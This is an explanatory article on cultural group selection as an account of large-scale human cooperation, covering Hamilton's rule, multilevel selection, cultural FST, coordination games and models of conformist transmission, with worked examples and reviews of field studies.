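# Competition between groups and cultural group selection in the evolution of human cooperation

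## The problem of cooperation among strangers and the idea of selection between groups

Cultural group selection is a hypothesis about how humans came to cooperate on a large scale. Human groups differ in what their members learn from one another, including their norms and institutions. Norms are shared standards of behaviour whose violation other members disapprove of or punish, and institutions are rules that change what people gain or lose by acting in a certain way. According to the hypothesis, cooperative customs spread because groups whose norms and institutions favoured cooperation conquered their neighbours, outgrew them, attracted their members or served as models for them. Researchers have worked on the idea since the 1980s but still disagree about how much of human cooperation it explains, partly because they do not all mean the same thing by it.

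People trade with, give to and fight beside unrelated people they may never meet again. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, call this a striking departure from the way other vertebrates cooperate. Warfare is the hardest case to explain, because participants can die. In *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare* (2011), Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd studied 88 recent raids by the Turkana, nomadic herders in East Africa who have no central political authority. The raiding parties had several hundred warriors, who were neither kin nor everyday associates. A man who hangs back is safer and still benefits from whatever the raid wins for the community. The raids continue even though some men do hang back or desert.

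Biologists usually explain cooperation by kinship, repeated interaction or reputation. Helping a relative can spread the helper's genes because the relative probably carries the same ones. Helping a partner one will meet again can benefit the helper because the partner can return the favour or refuse to, and helping in front of witnesses can do so because they will prefer a helpful associate later. These mechanisms work best in small groups. In a large group, the average member is hardly related to the others, few people know a stranger's record, and someone who responds to one shirker by withholding help from the whole group also hurts the contributors. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) wrote in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* that, in existing models, altruistic cooperation among non-relatives was stable only in small groups.

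One explanation for cooperation among strangers is that human instincts evolved in small bands of relatives and now lead people to help strangers by mistake. Evidence on hunter-gatherers has weakened this explanation. According to *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature*, a review of a book by Boyd, many hunter-gatherer groups are not small and closely related bands, and many bands organise even small joint tasks by means other than helping kin and trading favours. Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) raise another problem in *Super-additive cooperation*. In their models, a class of reciprocal strategies that theorists had generally ignored undermines cooperation even among partners who meet repeatedly, which makes it harder to treat kindness to strangers as a leftover from repeated dealings in the past. Competition between groups did not reliably support cooperation on its own either.

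### Darwin's tribes and the reaction of the 1960s

The idea that competition between groups might fill the gap is old. In *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874), Darwin imagined two tribes living in the same country and alike except that one had more courageous, sympathetic and faithful members. He argued that this tribe would win but would in time lose to another that was even better endowed, and that the social qualities would slowly spread through the world in this way.

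Darwin saw that it was hard to explain how so many members of one tribe came to have these qualities in the first place. He reasoned that the bravest men die in larger numbers than the rest, often without children, and he thought it "extremely doubtful" that loyal and kindly parents raise more offspring than treacherous parents of the same tribe. In his view, people come to help others partly because they learn that those who give help commonly receive it, but more because they love praise and dread blame. A man who dies for glory, he argued, may do his tribe more good by his example than by leaving children who inherit his character. He concluded that a high standard of morality gives an individual little or no advantage over his fellows but gives "an immense advantage to one tribe over another". Darwin's account contains much of the modern theory, but it does not clearly separate what a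 tribe teaches from what its members are born with, because he believed that habits practised over many generations probably become hereditary.

Many biologists of the next century used the idea more loosely and explained animal behaviour as being for the good of the species. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued in 1962 that animals restrain their own breeding to the benefit of the population. Darwin's difficulty applies at once: an animal that did not restrain itself would leave more offspring, and its descendants would take over. John Maynard Smith and George C. Williams made the case against such reasoning in the mid-1960s, and W. D. Hamilton supplied an alternative. Under Hamilton's rule a behaviour can spread when

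*rB − C* > 0,

where *C* is the cost to the actor's own lifetime reproduction, *B* is the benefit to the reproduction of others, and *r* is relatedness, meaning how much better than chance the actor's trait predicts the traits of those it interacts with. Relatedness is 0.5 between full siblings and 0.125 between cousins. When partners meet at random it is zero, and costly help cannot spread however large the benefit.

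The idea of selection between groups later returned in a more careful form as multilevel selection, an accounting method that splits evolutionary change into a part due to selection within groups and a part due to selection between them. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, treats this method and Hamilton's accounting as two perspectives on one process, although biologists disagree about how far the two are equivalent.

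### A worked case

Suppose that there are two groups of 100 people. Group A has 80 cooperators and group B has 20, and everyone else free-rides. Fitness here means the number of offspring. Everyone has a fitness of 10 plus 10 times the cooperators' share of the group, and cooperators pay 2. (The families are absurdly large, but only the proportions matter.)

| | Group A | Group B | Both together |
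|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 16 | 10 | |
| Offspring per free-rider | 18 | 12 | |
| Offspring of all cooperators | 1,280 | 200 | 1,480 |
| Offspring of all free-riders | 360 | 960 | 1,320 |
| Cooperators' share afterwards | 78.0% | 17.2% | 52.9% |

Free-riders outbreed cooperators in both groups, so the cooperators' share falls in each. Their share of the whole population still rises, because group A produces 1,640 offspring to group B's 1,160, and most of group A's offspring are cooperators. In multilevel accounting, selection between the groups adds 5.14 percentage points to the cooperators' share and selection within them subtracts 2.29, for a net gain of 2.86.

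Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. The average cooperator lives in a group in which 68% cooperate, and the average free-rider in one in which 32% do. The difference, 0.36, is the relatedness. Each cooperator gives up 2 to create a benefit of 10 spread over the whole group, so the net effect is 0.36 × 10 − 2 = 1.6, which is above zero. The break-even point is a relatedness of 0.2, at which a fifth of all the variation lies between the groups. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, a review of research on how migrants change, states that groups must vary more between them than within them, which is a stricter condition than this calculation requires.

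The gain does not last if the groups stay isolated from each other. Under the same rules, the cooperators' share of the population peaks at about 60% in the fifth generation and then declines, because by then nearly everyone belongs to group A, where free-riders are becoming more common. Cooperation can last only if some process keeps renewing the differences between groups or stops the cooperators' share from falling within them.

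Whether these cooperators are altruists depends on the definition. Strict altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's own lifetime reproduction and raises that of others, and these cooperators meet that definition. Each one's contribution lowers her reproduction by 2 and returns only 0.1 to her by raising the cooperators' share by one hundredth. She would have been better off by 1.9 as a free-rider.

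If the group has only four people and the formula stays the same, her contribution raises the share by a quarter. She gives up 2 and gets back 2.5, so she gains by cooperating, although a free-rider in the same group still does better than she does by 2. Multilevel theorists call her an altruist because selection within the group works against her. Followers of Hamilton do not, because she gains overall. Smith calls such behaviour weak altruism and points out that it can evolve in groups that form at random, whereas strict altruism needs cooperators to cluster together. Some economists use "altruism" more loosely, for any act that leaves a person worse off in the short term, even if a good reputation later makes up for the loss. Part of the disagreement over whether humans are altruists is therefore about what the word means.

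### Why migration threatens genes more than customs

The result in the worked case depends on the gap between 80% and 20%, and migration narrows such gaps. Suppose the trait is genetic and one person in ten moves to a randomly chosen group each generation. Migration alone shrinks the gap from 60 percentage points to 54, then 49, then 44. After three generations, relatedness has dropped from 0.36 to 0.19, which is below the break-even point.

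A migration rate of one in ten is a reasonable guess. Mesoudi (2018), in *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation*, cites estimates that between 10% and 33% of people leave their community of birth during their lives, in places as different as !Kung and Oxfordshire villages. He simulated five groups that began completely different. When nothing opposed migration, the differences disappeared within 300 steps if 1% of people moved at each step, within 30 if 10% moved, and within 10 if 30% did. People presumably move between villages of their own people more often than between rival peoples, so the 1% rate may be more realistic for competition between tribes. Even so, Smith concludes that genetic group selection is unlikely to have played a major role in human evolution.

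Migration need not erase learned differences between groups, because migrants can change their habits even though they cannot change their genes. If newcomers to group A take up cooperation and newcomers to group B take up free-riding, the groups stay different. There is good evidence that migrants and their descendants do change. In studies that Mesoudi reviews, second-generation British Bangladeshis had moved about halfway from their parents' values towards those of the surrounding population on measures of collectivism. The studies also found that among migrant families in the United States, 23 of 26 attitudes had moved at least halfway by the fourth generation. But British Bangladeshi religiosity and family contact hardly changed between the first and second generations. These are also families in modern states, and nobody has comparable measurements for the small societies in which cultural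 group selection is supposed to have begun. Handley and Mathew, who treat the adoption of local practices as a premise of the theory, described the supporting evidence in 2020 as mainly indirect.

Even when newcomers adopt local ways, locals may still abandon a costly custom. Mesoudi shows this in a second model, where payoffs have the same form as in the worked case. A cooperator receives 1 + *bp* − *c* and a free-rider receives 1 + *bp*, where *p* is the cooperators' share, *b* the benefit and *c* the cost. Because the free-rider always does better, if people copy those they see succeeding, cooperation disappears soon after the first free-rider appears, as it would if the trait were genetic. Learned cooperation therefore needs further support, and theorists disagree about what provides it.

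### Three versions of the theory

Smith sorts the answers into three versions of cultural group selection, which make different predictions about people.

In the version Smith calls "maladaptive", people copy blindly. He takes an example from Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, two founders of the field. A religious group whose members help one another exchanges migrants with a non-religious group whose members help nobody. The believers are strict altruists who would have more offspring if they gave up their religion, and some do drift away from it. But most people, including newcomers, copy the majority around them, so the religious group stays mostly religious and outcompetes its neighbour. Copying the majority can persist because it is a good rule for most things, such as how to find food, and a mind that made an exception for cooperation might use more resources than the exception saved.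 Smith doubts that people copy so blindly when it comes to cooperation, because in economic games they have tended to imitate the highest earners, who were the most selfish players, and cooperation often fell as a result.

In the "normative" version, cooperating is in each person's interest. If everyone punishes those who break a norm, and also those who fail to punish, each person does best to comply. Such punishment can sustain a ruinous norm as securely as a useful one, so different groups settle on different self-sustaining norms. Competition then favours the groups whose norms happen to be useful, a process known as equilibrium selection. Nobody in this version is an altruist in either of Smith's senses. Boyd has written that the theory predicts that norms resting on self-interest will tend to benefit the group, "not that people will be altruists". Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis disagree,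 and regard the punishing itself as a sacrifice.

The remaining version, which Smith calls "mechanism-neutral", leaves open how people acquire their behaviour. Peter Turchin and Paul Smaldino, among others, argue that institutions requiring sacrifice persist because groups without them lose to groups that have them, above all in war. The sacrifice can be of the weak kind, since a member who makes it to help the group survive may survive with the group. *Why humans might help strangers*, a survey of explanations for helping, adds that individual and group interests align more closely as competition between groups grows stronger. If the competition stopped, the institutions would probably become simpler and less demanding, whereas in the other two versions cooperation is stable inside the group and would continue after the competition that spread it had ended.

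Only the version based on blind copying predicts strict altruism. Evidence that people do not copy blindly therefore does not refute the other two versions, though some critics have offered it against cultural group selection as a whole. The normative version predicts that people cooperate because they benefit from it, but theories without group competition predict this too.

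## Measuring how much groups differ in culture

Competition between groups can favour a cooperative custom only if some groups have more of it than others. Researchers measure such differences with a statistic called FST, which the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1949 to describe how populations differ in their genes. FST is the share of all variation in a trait that lies between groups:

FST = variance between groups ÷ total variance

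FST is 0 when every group contains the same mix of people, and 1 when the groups differ and everyone within a group is alike. Researchers call it cultural FST when they measure it for learned traits.

The two groups in the worked case had 80% and 20% cooperators. For a trait that people either have or lack, the total variance is the overall share with the trait times the share without it, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's share differs from the average by 0.3, so the variance between the groups is 0.3² = 0.09. FST is therefore 0.09 ÷ 0.25 = 0.36, which equals the relatedness in the worked case. The two match because both measure how much more likely cooperators are than free-riders to have cooperators around them.

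### The threshold for a costly trait

How large FST must be depends on what cooperation costs and what it achieves. Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote*, start from the standard case, in which a person's fitness is

*w* = *w*₀ + *bp* − *cx*.

These are the payoffs of Mesoudi's second model, except that the baseline can be any value *w*₀ instead of 1. As before, *p* is the cooperators' share of the group, and *x* is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a free-rider. Theorists call these payoffs additive because the cost *c* and the benefit *b* of cooperating stay the same no matter how many others cooperate.

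George Price's equation gives the two parts of multilevel accounting:

average fitness × change in the cooperators' overall share = covariance of group fitness with group share + average covariance of fitness with the trait inside groups

The part between groups comes from the fact that a group's average fitness is *w*₀ + (*b* − *c*)*p*. More cooperative groups do better at a rate of *b* − *c*, so this part equals (*b* − *c*) times the variance between groups. Inside a group everyone enjoys the same benefit and only the cost separates cooperators from free-riders, so the other part equals −*c* times the variance within groups. Added together, they come to *b* times the variance between groups minus *c* times the total variance. The trait spreads when this sum is positive, which means when

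FST > *c*/*b*.

In the worked case *b* was 10 and *c* was 2, so the threshold is 0.2, and the groups' FST of 0.36 exceeds it. If the groups instead have 60% and 40% cooperators, the overall share is still one half and *b* and *c* are unchanged, but the variance between groups is only 0.01 and FST is 0.04. Selection between groups then adds 8 × 0.01 = 0.08 and selection within them subtracts 2 × 0.24 = 0.48. Dividing the difference by the average fitness of 14 gives a fall of 2.86 percentage points in the cooperators' share, equal to the rise in the worked case.

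For two groups of equal size that average 50%, FST is the square of the gap between them. Tripling the gap from 20 points to 60 therefore multiplies FST by nine, from 0.04 to 0.36. In this example, cooperation breaks even at a gap of about 45 points, which is very large for two neighbouring societies.

The condition takes another form in some papers, such as *Applying a cultural multilevel selection framework to the adoption of sustainable management* (Hillis, Bell and colleagues, 2017), where the group benefit divided by the individual cost must exceed (1 − FST)/FST. This is the same threshold if "group benefit" means the benefit net of the cost, *b* − *c*. At an FST of 0.2, the threshold is 4, which is the ratio when *b* − *c* is 8 and *c* is 2.

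The threshold also assumes that a group with higher average fitness can grow accordingly. If its members compete mainly with one another for a fixed amount of land, their cooperation may not help the group grow.

### What surveys of nations show

Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality*, compared cultural and genetic differences between neighbouring countries. They calculated cultural FST for each pair from answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll about beliefs and values, and took genetic distances from published work. The average was about 0.08 for culture and about 0.005 for genes.

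Under the additive rule, a trait with an FST of 0.08 spreads if its benefit is more than 12.5 times its cost. At an FST of 0.005, the benefit must be more than 200 times the cost. This is good evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that culture gives selection between groups more scope than genes do, but much weaker evidence that culture gives it enough scope for cooperation to spread. In the worked case the benefit was five times the cost, so cooperation would decline if the two groups were average neighbouring countries.

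Bell and his co-authors believed that their estimates of cultural FST were too low, according to a passage quoted in Cognition and Culture's *The cultural group selection hypothesis*. This is plausible because careless or misunderstood answers make people in the same country look more different from one another than they are, which lowers FST. Poor translation between languages, however, can raise it. An average over many questions can also hide a few norms on which countries differ sharply.

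Beheim and Bell point out that comparing groups in pairs also limits how high FST can be. Suppose that 10% of people in two equal groups, taken together, follow some custom. The groups differ most if 20% of one group and nobody in the other follow it, which gives an FST of only 0.11. A low FST for a rare custom may therefore mean that the groups differ almost as much as they can. The genetic figure, which comes from modern nations, may be too low for the foraging groups in which any genes for cooperation would have spread, because those groups were far smaller and small groups usually drift further apart.

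In 2020 Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues, including Bell, used the same survey and the same statistic to build scales of cultural distance from the United States and from China. In the Nautilus interview *The Cultural Distances Between Us*, Muthukrishna explains the method using eye colour. If everyone in one population has blue eyes and everyone in another has brown, all the variation lies between the populations and FST is 1. Geneticists repeat the calculation at many places in the genome, and his team treated each survey question as one of those places. Because the method compares how often people choose each answer, it suits questions whose answers have no natural order, such as whether a government's priority should be keeping order, fighting rising prices or protecting free speech.

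Muthukrishna's team built their scale to find out how far psychological findings from American volunteers might apply elsewhere, not to test cultural group selection. But their results bear on the choice of groups, because anyone who calculates FST between nations assumes that nations are the units that matter. The regions of the United States were relatively alike, but a country whose regions differ widely may not be one cultural group. Researchers who analysed the answers of some 243,000 people in 88 countries also found that those who shared a religious tradition and a level of commitment to it were more alike, even when they lived in different countries.

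### Whether the answers reflect cooperation

The survey figures include opinions about matters such as prices and free speech, which are not acts of cooperation. Such an opinion has no clear cost to the person who holds it and no clear benefit to the group, so there is no *c*/*b* to compare with its FST. The figures show that learned traits in general differ more between nations than genes do, but they support a conclusion about cooperation only if cooperative norms vary about as much as other opinions.

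Defenders of the theory can cite *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, which found that Kenyan herders were more willing to cooperate with members of culturally similar ethnic groups. A more direct answer is to calculate FST for behaviour that requires some sacrifice.

Hillis and colleagues did this for 44 environmentally friendly practices among winegrowers in three regions of California: Napa Valley, the Central Coast and Lodi. In one survey, 120 industry experts rated each practice's cost to the grower, benefit to the grower and benefit to the public. In another, 822 growers reported which practices they used. The regions hardly differed on many practices, so those practices could spread through group selection only if their benefit to the group far outweighed their private cost. On a few practices, the regions differed enough for a much smaller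 benefit to suffice. Hillis and colleagues could not say which practices had a large enough benefit relative to their cost, because the experts had used seven-point scales, on which a 6 does not mean three times as much as a 2.

The study also shows that FST is often irrelevant, because some of the practices were profitable for the individual grower and such practices can spread without competition between regions. An average over all traits, like the one for nations, mixes traits that benefit the individual with those that disadvantage the individual, which the theory is meant to explain. These data also come from survey answers, though about what people do. Only 39% of the growers replied, and Hillis and colleagues suspected that those who cared about the environment were more likely to reply.

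*Hunter-Gatherers Maintain Assortativity in Cooperation despite High Levels of Residential Change* (2018) reports an experiment with the Hadza of Tanzania. In four years between 2010 and 2016, researchers had 383 people from 56 camps play a public goods game. In this game, each player receives a stake and decides how much of it to put into a common pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally among the players. The group earns most if everyone contributes, but each player earns most by keeping the stake.

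In each of the four years, contributions varied a good deal between camps and little within them. This is surprising because the Hadza move often and live mostly with people who are not close relatives, which should reduce differences between camps. The differences could persist if generous people sought each other's company. But among the 137 people with data from two or more years, the researchers found little evidence that a person's generosity was stable over the years, or that people who had given similar amounts were more likely to live together later. The best predictor of what someone gave in a given year was the average contribution of their campmates that year.

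The Hadza result avoids the problem of relying on opinions, since the players gave up something of value. It also fits the idea that newcomers adopt local customs. It is much less certain whether a camp passes on its level of generosity. Competition can spread a custom only if the winning groups keep it afterwards, including when they grow and split. The data fit learned norms, but they fit reciprocity equally well, since people may give more when those around them give more, and stop when they live with different people.

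### Gradients and local conditions

Even a high FST for a costly behaviour may not mean that the groups are separate. Critics of cultural group selection have argued that apparently distinct groups can be parts of a cline, a gradual change across space. For example, the share of people who follow a custom might fall in equal steps from 95% to 5% across ten villages along a road. If a researcher divides the villages halfway along the road, the two "groups" average 75% and 25%, with an FST of 0.25. The two villages on either side of the dividing line, at 55% and 45%, differ by 10 percentage points, like every other pair of neighbours, and have an FST of 0.01. If villages compete mainly with their neighbours, the lower FST is the relevant one.

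The line between groups is sometimes real, however. If the five villages on each side have a common chief and fight as one army, the higher figure applies, however gradually the custom changes along the road. Beheim and Bell add that peoples on opposite sides of an ethnic frontier often have very different norms and institutions. Researchers can test which description fits each case by checking whether two people on opposite sides of a border differ more than two people equally far apart on the same side, which an average FST between countries does not show.

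Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace raised a different problem in *Demography and ecology drive variation in cooperation across human populations* (2011). Earlier experiments had found that small-scale societies differ widely in how people play economic games, and supporters of cultural group selection took this as evidence of different norms. But those experiments had mostly sampled one community from each society. Communities differ in size, age structure and surroundings as well as in culture, and researchers cannot tell which of these explains the differences in play from one community per society.

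Lamba and Mace therefore kept the ethnic group constant. In 16 villages of the Pahari Korwa, a people of central India, they ran a public goods game with money and observed how people divided up salt, which is valued there. The villages differed about as much as entire societies had in the earlier work. Part of the variation was related to demography. Contributions in the game were related to a player's age and the size of their social network, while decisions about salt were related to the size of the village and the number of adult sisters a person had there. Lamba and Mace concluded that the existing comparisons between societies could not count as support for cultural group selection.

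That conclusion seems right about the comparisons, but the experiment does not show that norms are unimportant. Demography accounted for only some of the variation, and villages of one people can have different norms, so a supporter of the theory may regard each village as its own cultural group. People may also learn a norm that arose from local conditions and keep it when those conditions change. But if generosity depends on village size, a generous village that conquers its neighbours and doubles in population may stop being generous. Only differences that a group would keep in new circumstances can spread by competition, and nobody has worked out how much of the measured FST consists of such differences. The same doubt applies to the Hadza camps, since they too belong to one people.

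### When payoffs depend on what others do

The rule that FST must exceed *c*/*b* holds only when payoffs are additive, and in much of social life they are not. Someone who jumps a queue meets disapproval where everyone else waits, but loses little where nobody queues. Beheim and Bell therefore replaced the fixed cost and benefit with payoffs that depend on how many people adopt a behavior. They found that greater differences between groups can either help or hinder the spread of a group-beneficial trait.

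Their example of a game in which differences between groups help is the Stag Hunt. A stag hunter gets 5 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise, while a hare hunter always gets 2. If a share *p* of the group hunts stag, stag hunters earn 5*p* on average, so they do better than hare hunters once *p* is above 40%. Suppose that 30% of the whole population hunts stag. If every group has the same 30%, stag hunters earn only 1.5 and their custom dies out. If all the stag hunters live in groups of their own, they earn 5 and the custom spreads. The two customs do equally well when FST is one seventh.

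The game that Beheim and Bell call the Invisible Hand rewards a division of labour. They cite the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who need a harpooner, a helmsman, a sailmaker and a blacksmith. In the game, two people who both do job A get 5 each, two who both do job B get 2 each, and two who do different jobs get 6 each. A group does best when 80% of its members do job A. Suppose one person in ten does job A. If these people are spread evenly over all groups, they earn 5.9 on average and the others earn 2.4, a lead of 3.5. If they live in groups of their own, they earn 5 and the others earn 2, so the lead shrinks to 3. If these payoffs are added to the worked case's baseline of 10, job A spreads more slowly when the groups differ more.

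The table gives the average lead of one behaviour over the other when people are evenly spread (FST of 0) and when they live only with others who behave as they do (FST of 1). It also includes Pure Coordination, a game in which the two options are equally good as long as everyone picks the same one, as with driving on the left or the right.

| Game | Overall share of the behaviour | Lead at FST = 0 | Lead at FST = 1 |
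|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt (hunting stag) | 30% | −0.5 | +3 |
| Invisible Hand (job A) | 10% | +3.5 | +3 |
| Invisible Hand (job A) | 50% | +1.5 | +3 |
| Pure Coordination (option A) | 50% | +0.5 | 0 |

In the Invisible Hand, separation slows the spread of job A when fewer than 20% of people do it and speeds the spread above that point, but faster spread does not make people better off. When 80% do job A, evenly mixed groups earn 5.2 per person, while fully separated groups earn an average of 4.4 because nobody has a partner in the other job. In Pure Coordination, people in separated groups have no reason to leave their own group's convention, and neither convention spreads at the other's expense.

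The games differ in who gains when a behaviour becomes more common. In the Stag Hunt, an additional stag hunter helps the other stag hunters and doesn't harm the hare hunters. In the Invisible Hand, an additional person in job A helps those in job B and slightly hurts those already in job A. A higher FST strengthens selection for a group-beneficial behaviour when an increase in that behaviour harms nobody in the group. When the increase harms some members, the effect of a higher FST depends on how common the behaviour already is.

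Sociologists have found less trust in ethnically mixed neighbourhoods, while economists have linked immigration to higher wages and more innovation in growing cities. Beheim and Bell suggest that both findings may arise because mixing lowers FST, which hurts where people need to share a norm but helps where they gain from having different skills.

The Stag Hunt is probably the more important case for cultural group selection, since it resembles the "normative" version of the theory, in which each person does best to follow whatever norm the rest of the group follows. The average FST between neighbouring countries, 0.08, again looks modest in this game. At that value, stag hunting spreads once about 35% of the population hunts stag, compared with 40% if the groups did not differ. A rare norm needs a much higher FST to spread, close to 0.4 when hardly anyone follows it. The FST of a norm is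 therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common the norm is, and a norm with a low FST may be under stronger selection than one with a high FST.

All these calculations also take FST as given and work out a single step of change. FST changes over many steps, and competition tends to lower it, because people who copy a more successful group or move into it make the groups more alike.

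## How copying the majority keeps groups different

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson proposed in the 1980s that what they called conformist transmission can keep groups different even when people move between them and copy outsiders. Conformist transmission means copying the majority with a probability greater than the majority's share of the group. If 70% of a village shares food with strangers, someone who copies a random villager has a 70% chance of taking up the custom, and a conformist has a higher chance.

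In the simplest version there are two customs, and each learner looks at three random members of the group. When all three follow the same custom, the learner adopts it. When two of the three follow it, an unbiased learner adopts it with a probability of 2/3 and a conformist with a probability of 2/3 + *D*/3, where *D* is the strength of conformity, from 0 to 1. If *p* is the custom's share of the group now, averaging over all the trios that learners might meet gives its share in the next generation:

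*p′* = *p* + *D p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

The last term is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when *p* is below one half. With *D* = 0.2, a custom followed by 60% of the group rises to 61% in the next generation and to 95% after about 23 generations, while a custom at 40% declines at the same pace. Two groups that start at 60% and 40% therefore grow more different until each is nearly uniform, even though everyone in both groups learns by the same rule.

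The formula becomes *p′* = *p* when *D* = 0. Unbiased copying preserves a difference between isolated groups but does not restore it once people start to mix. Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, give the example of two neighbouring peoples who disagree about the proper bride price. In each, 95% of people learn from their own side and 5% from the other. The difference shrinks by 10% per generation, not the 5% that Henrich and Boyd give, because both peoples move towards each other. Half of it is gone within seven generations.

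### Conformity against outside copying

Suppose now that a share *m* of all learning comes from outside the group, and that half the people outside follow the custom. Each generation the group's share first changes by the conformist rule and then becomes (1 − *m*)*p′* + *m*/2. The groups stop changing when the two forces balance, at which point

FST = 1 − 2*m* / [*D*(1 − *m*)].

The table gives results for *D* = 0.2 from a simplified calculation that leaves out costs, errors and chance. The calculation is an illustration and does not come from a published study. The last column shows what happens to a group whose members all follow the custom at the start, if nobody outside the group follows it.

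| Outside copying rate (*m*) | Groups settle near | FST | A lone group among outsiders without the custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 95% and 5% | 0.80 | settles near 86% |
| 0.05 | 84% and 16% | 0.47 | loses the custom |
| 0.10 | 50% and 50% | 0 | loses the custom |

An FST of 0.80 is ten times the average that Bell and his colleagues found between neighbouring countries. Under the additive rule, a cooperative custom could then spread if its benefit were only 1.25 times its cost. But the result is sensitive to *m*, and the difference between the groups eventually disappears if *m* exceeds about 0.09. Conformity still slows the loss. If the groups start at 80% and 20%, as in the worked case, and *m* is 0.10, relatedness takes nine generations to fall below the break-even point of 0.2, compared with three without conformity.

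The lone group loses its custom more easily because every outsider its members copy follows the other custom. It keeps its own only if *m* is below about 2.4%. Cooperation must have started as a local exception, so conformity would have worked against it at first, as it does against any rare custom.

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, accept that something other than conformity must first make a cooperative custom common in at least one group. In a small group, chance could make it common. They also imagine a lakeside village where low-status fishermen have formed a small cooperative. The weather changes, fish becomes the main source of protein, and the other villagers start to copy the fishermen, including their habit of cooperating. Conformity can then preserve the custom if mixing between groups is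 limited. Laurent Lehmann and Marcus Feldman, however, assumed that groups mix completely every generation, and found that conformity makes altruism harder to evolve.

### How much conformity is enough

Mesoudi added the same idea to the five-group simulation described earlier, in which migration alone erased all differences. His parameter *a* plays the same role as *D*, and the two rules are identical when there are two customs and each learner observes three people. In his main runs, each learner observed five people. When 1% of people moved at each step, an *a* of only 0.02 kept FST at about 0.35, and an *a* of 0.1 kept it at about 0.87. When 10% moved, an *a* of 0.2 was enough to keep FST at about 0.35.

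The last of these results differs from the table, where the same strength of conformity fails at the same rate of mixing, because its learners consult more people and so identify the local majority more reliably. If learners in the simplified calculation consult five people instead of three, the groups settle near 76% and 24% at *m* = 0.10. In Mesoudi's simulation, learners who consulted only three people could not preserve any difference between groups when 30% moved at each step, however conformist they were. When more than half moved, no amount of conformity could preserve a difference.

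Conformity also has no effect if people learn only from those who already agree with them, because they never see a majority and a minority to choose between. For the same reason, an enclave can resist the customs around it. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* cites evidence that immigrants' values move further towards those of the wider society when fewer people of their own background live around them. People conform to the majority they meet, which may be that of their neighbourhood, so conformity can preserve differences within a nation as well as between nations.

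In Mesoudi's second model, free-riders from a large population migrate into a group of cooperators, and more come when the group is doing well. With up to 10% arriving at each step and learners consulting five people, the strength of conformity, *a*, had to be around 0.4 for cooperation to survive. Cooperation fell to almost nothing in about 100 steps when *a* was 0.1, compared with several thousand steps when there was no conformity. Weak conformity sped up the decline because conformity favours free-riding once free-riders are the majority.

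Mesoudi tentatively concluded from the studies of migrants' families that people acculturate easily enough to meet such requirements. He called this a very loose comparison, and it is even looser than it appears, because a migrant's child who copied neighbours at random would also pick up mostly local customs. The local majority persists because newcomers and locals together copy it more often than they would by copying at random, and the studies of migrants did not measure that.

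### When cooperation is costly

The threshold of 0.4 comes from runs in which nobody copied high earners within the group. If free-riders earn more and people copy success, conformity has a second force to overcome. Suppose that copying success would by itself reduce the cooperators' share by *s p*(1 − *p*) per generation, where *s* is larger when cooperation costs more or when people pay more attention to earnings. Leaving outsiders aside, the cooperators' share then changes by

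*p*(1 − *p*)[*D*(2*p* − 1) − *s*].

With *D* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.1, cooperation grows only in groups where more than 75% already cooperate. At the same *D*, cooperation declines in every group if *s* is above 0.2. Conformity can therefore maintain strict altruism, as the "maladaptive" version of cultural group selection requires, but only where cooperators are already common and the majority's behavior influences people more than payoffs do.

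In *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour* (2013), Molleman, Pen and Weissing modelled the two kinds of copying together and concluded that conformity on balance hinders the evolution of cooperation. This may be because, with the values used in the arithmetic above, free-riding needs only a quarter of the group to grow.

### Why people might have evolved to conform

If conformity often favours bad customs, its evolution needs an explanation. The usual one is that a majority can be better informed than any one of its members. Suppose that 60% of people have worked out which of two tools is better. A learner who copies one person at random chooses correctly 60% of the time, while one who follows the majority of five people chosen at random does so 68% of the time. If most people are wrong, following the majority does worse than copying one person at random. When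 only 40% have the better tool, following the majority of five succeeds 32% of the time.

Henrich and Boyd's paper was partly a reply to the psychologist John Tooby, who had argued that conformists would keep old habits when the environment changed, because a newly useful behaviour is rare at first. Henrich and Boyd simulated populations in which the better of two behaviours differed from place to place and could switch over time. People could learn from experience or from others, and genes determined how much they relied on others and how conformist they were. At the start, nearly everyone learned from their own experience and had no tendency to conform. Each simulation ran for 300,000 generations.

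Henrich and Boyd found that strong conformity evolved under most conditions, provided there was some migration. Even when the environment switched in 30% of generations, the few people who learned from others did best when they favoured the majority. Conformity weakened when people's own experience was almost useless, because the majority was then hardly better informed than a random person. It also weakened when experience was so accurate that people hardly needed to learn from others.

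In this model, people tend to learn from experience what is good for them, so the majority is a useful guide to tools, crops or hunting methods. But when a cooperative custom requires personal sacrifice, people would more often learn from experience that they do better by free-riding, and conformity would amplify that tendency too. The model therefore supports the idea that people conform about cooperation only if they cannot easily use different learning rules for different matters, or if cooperating benefits the individual.

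Eriksson and Coultas (2009), in *Are people really conformist-biased?*, deny that people have a conformist bias. They cite Bibb Latané and Sharon Wolf's theory in social psychology that each additional person has less influence than the one before. A small minority then has more influence per person than a large majority, which implies a bias against conformity. In Eriksson and Coultas's experiment, participants saw the responses of hypothetical other people and showed no conformist bias.

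### What the experiments measured

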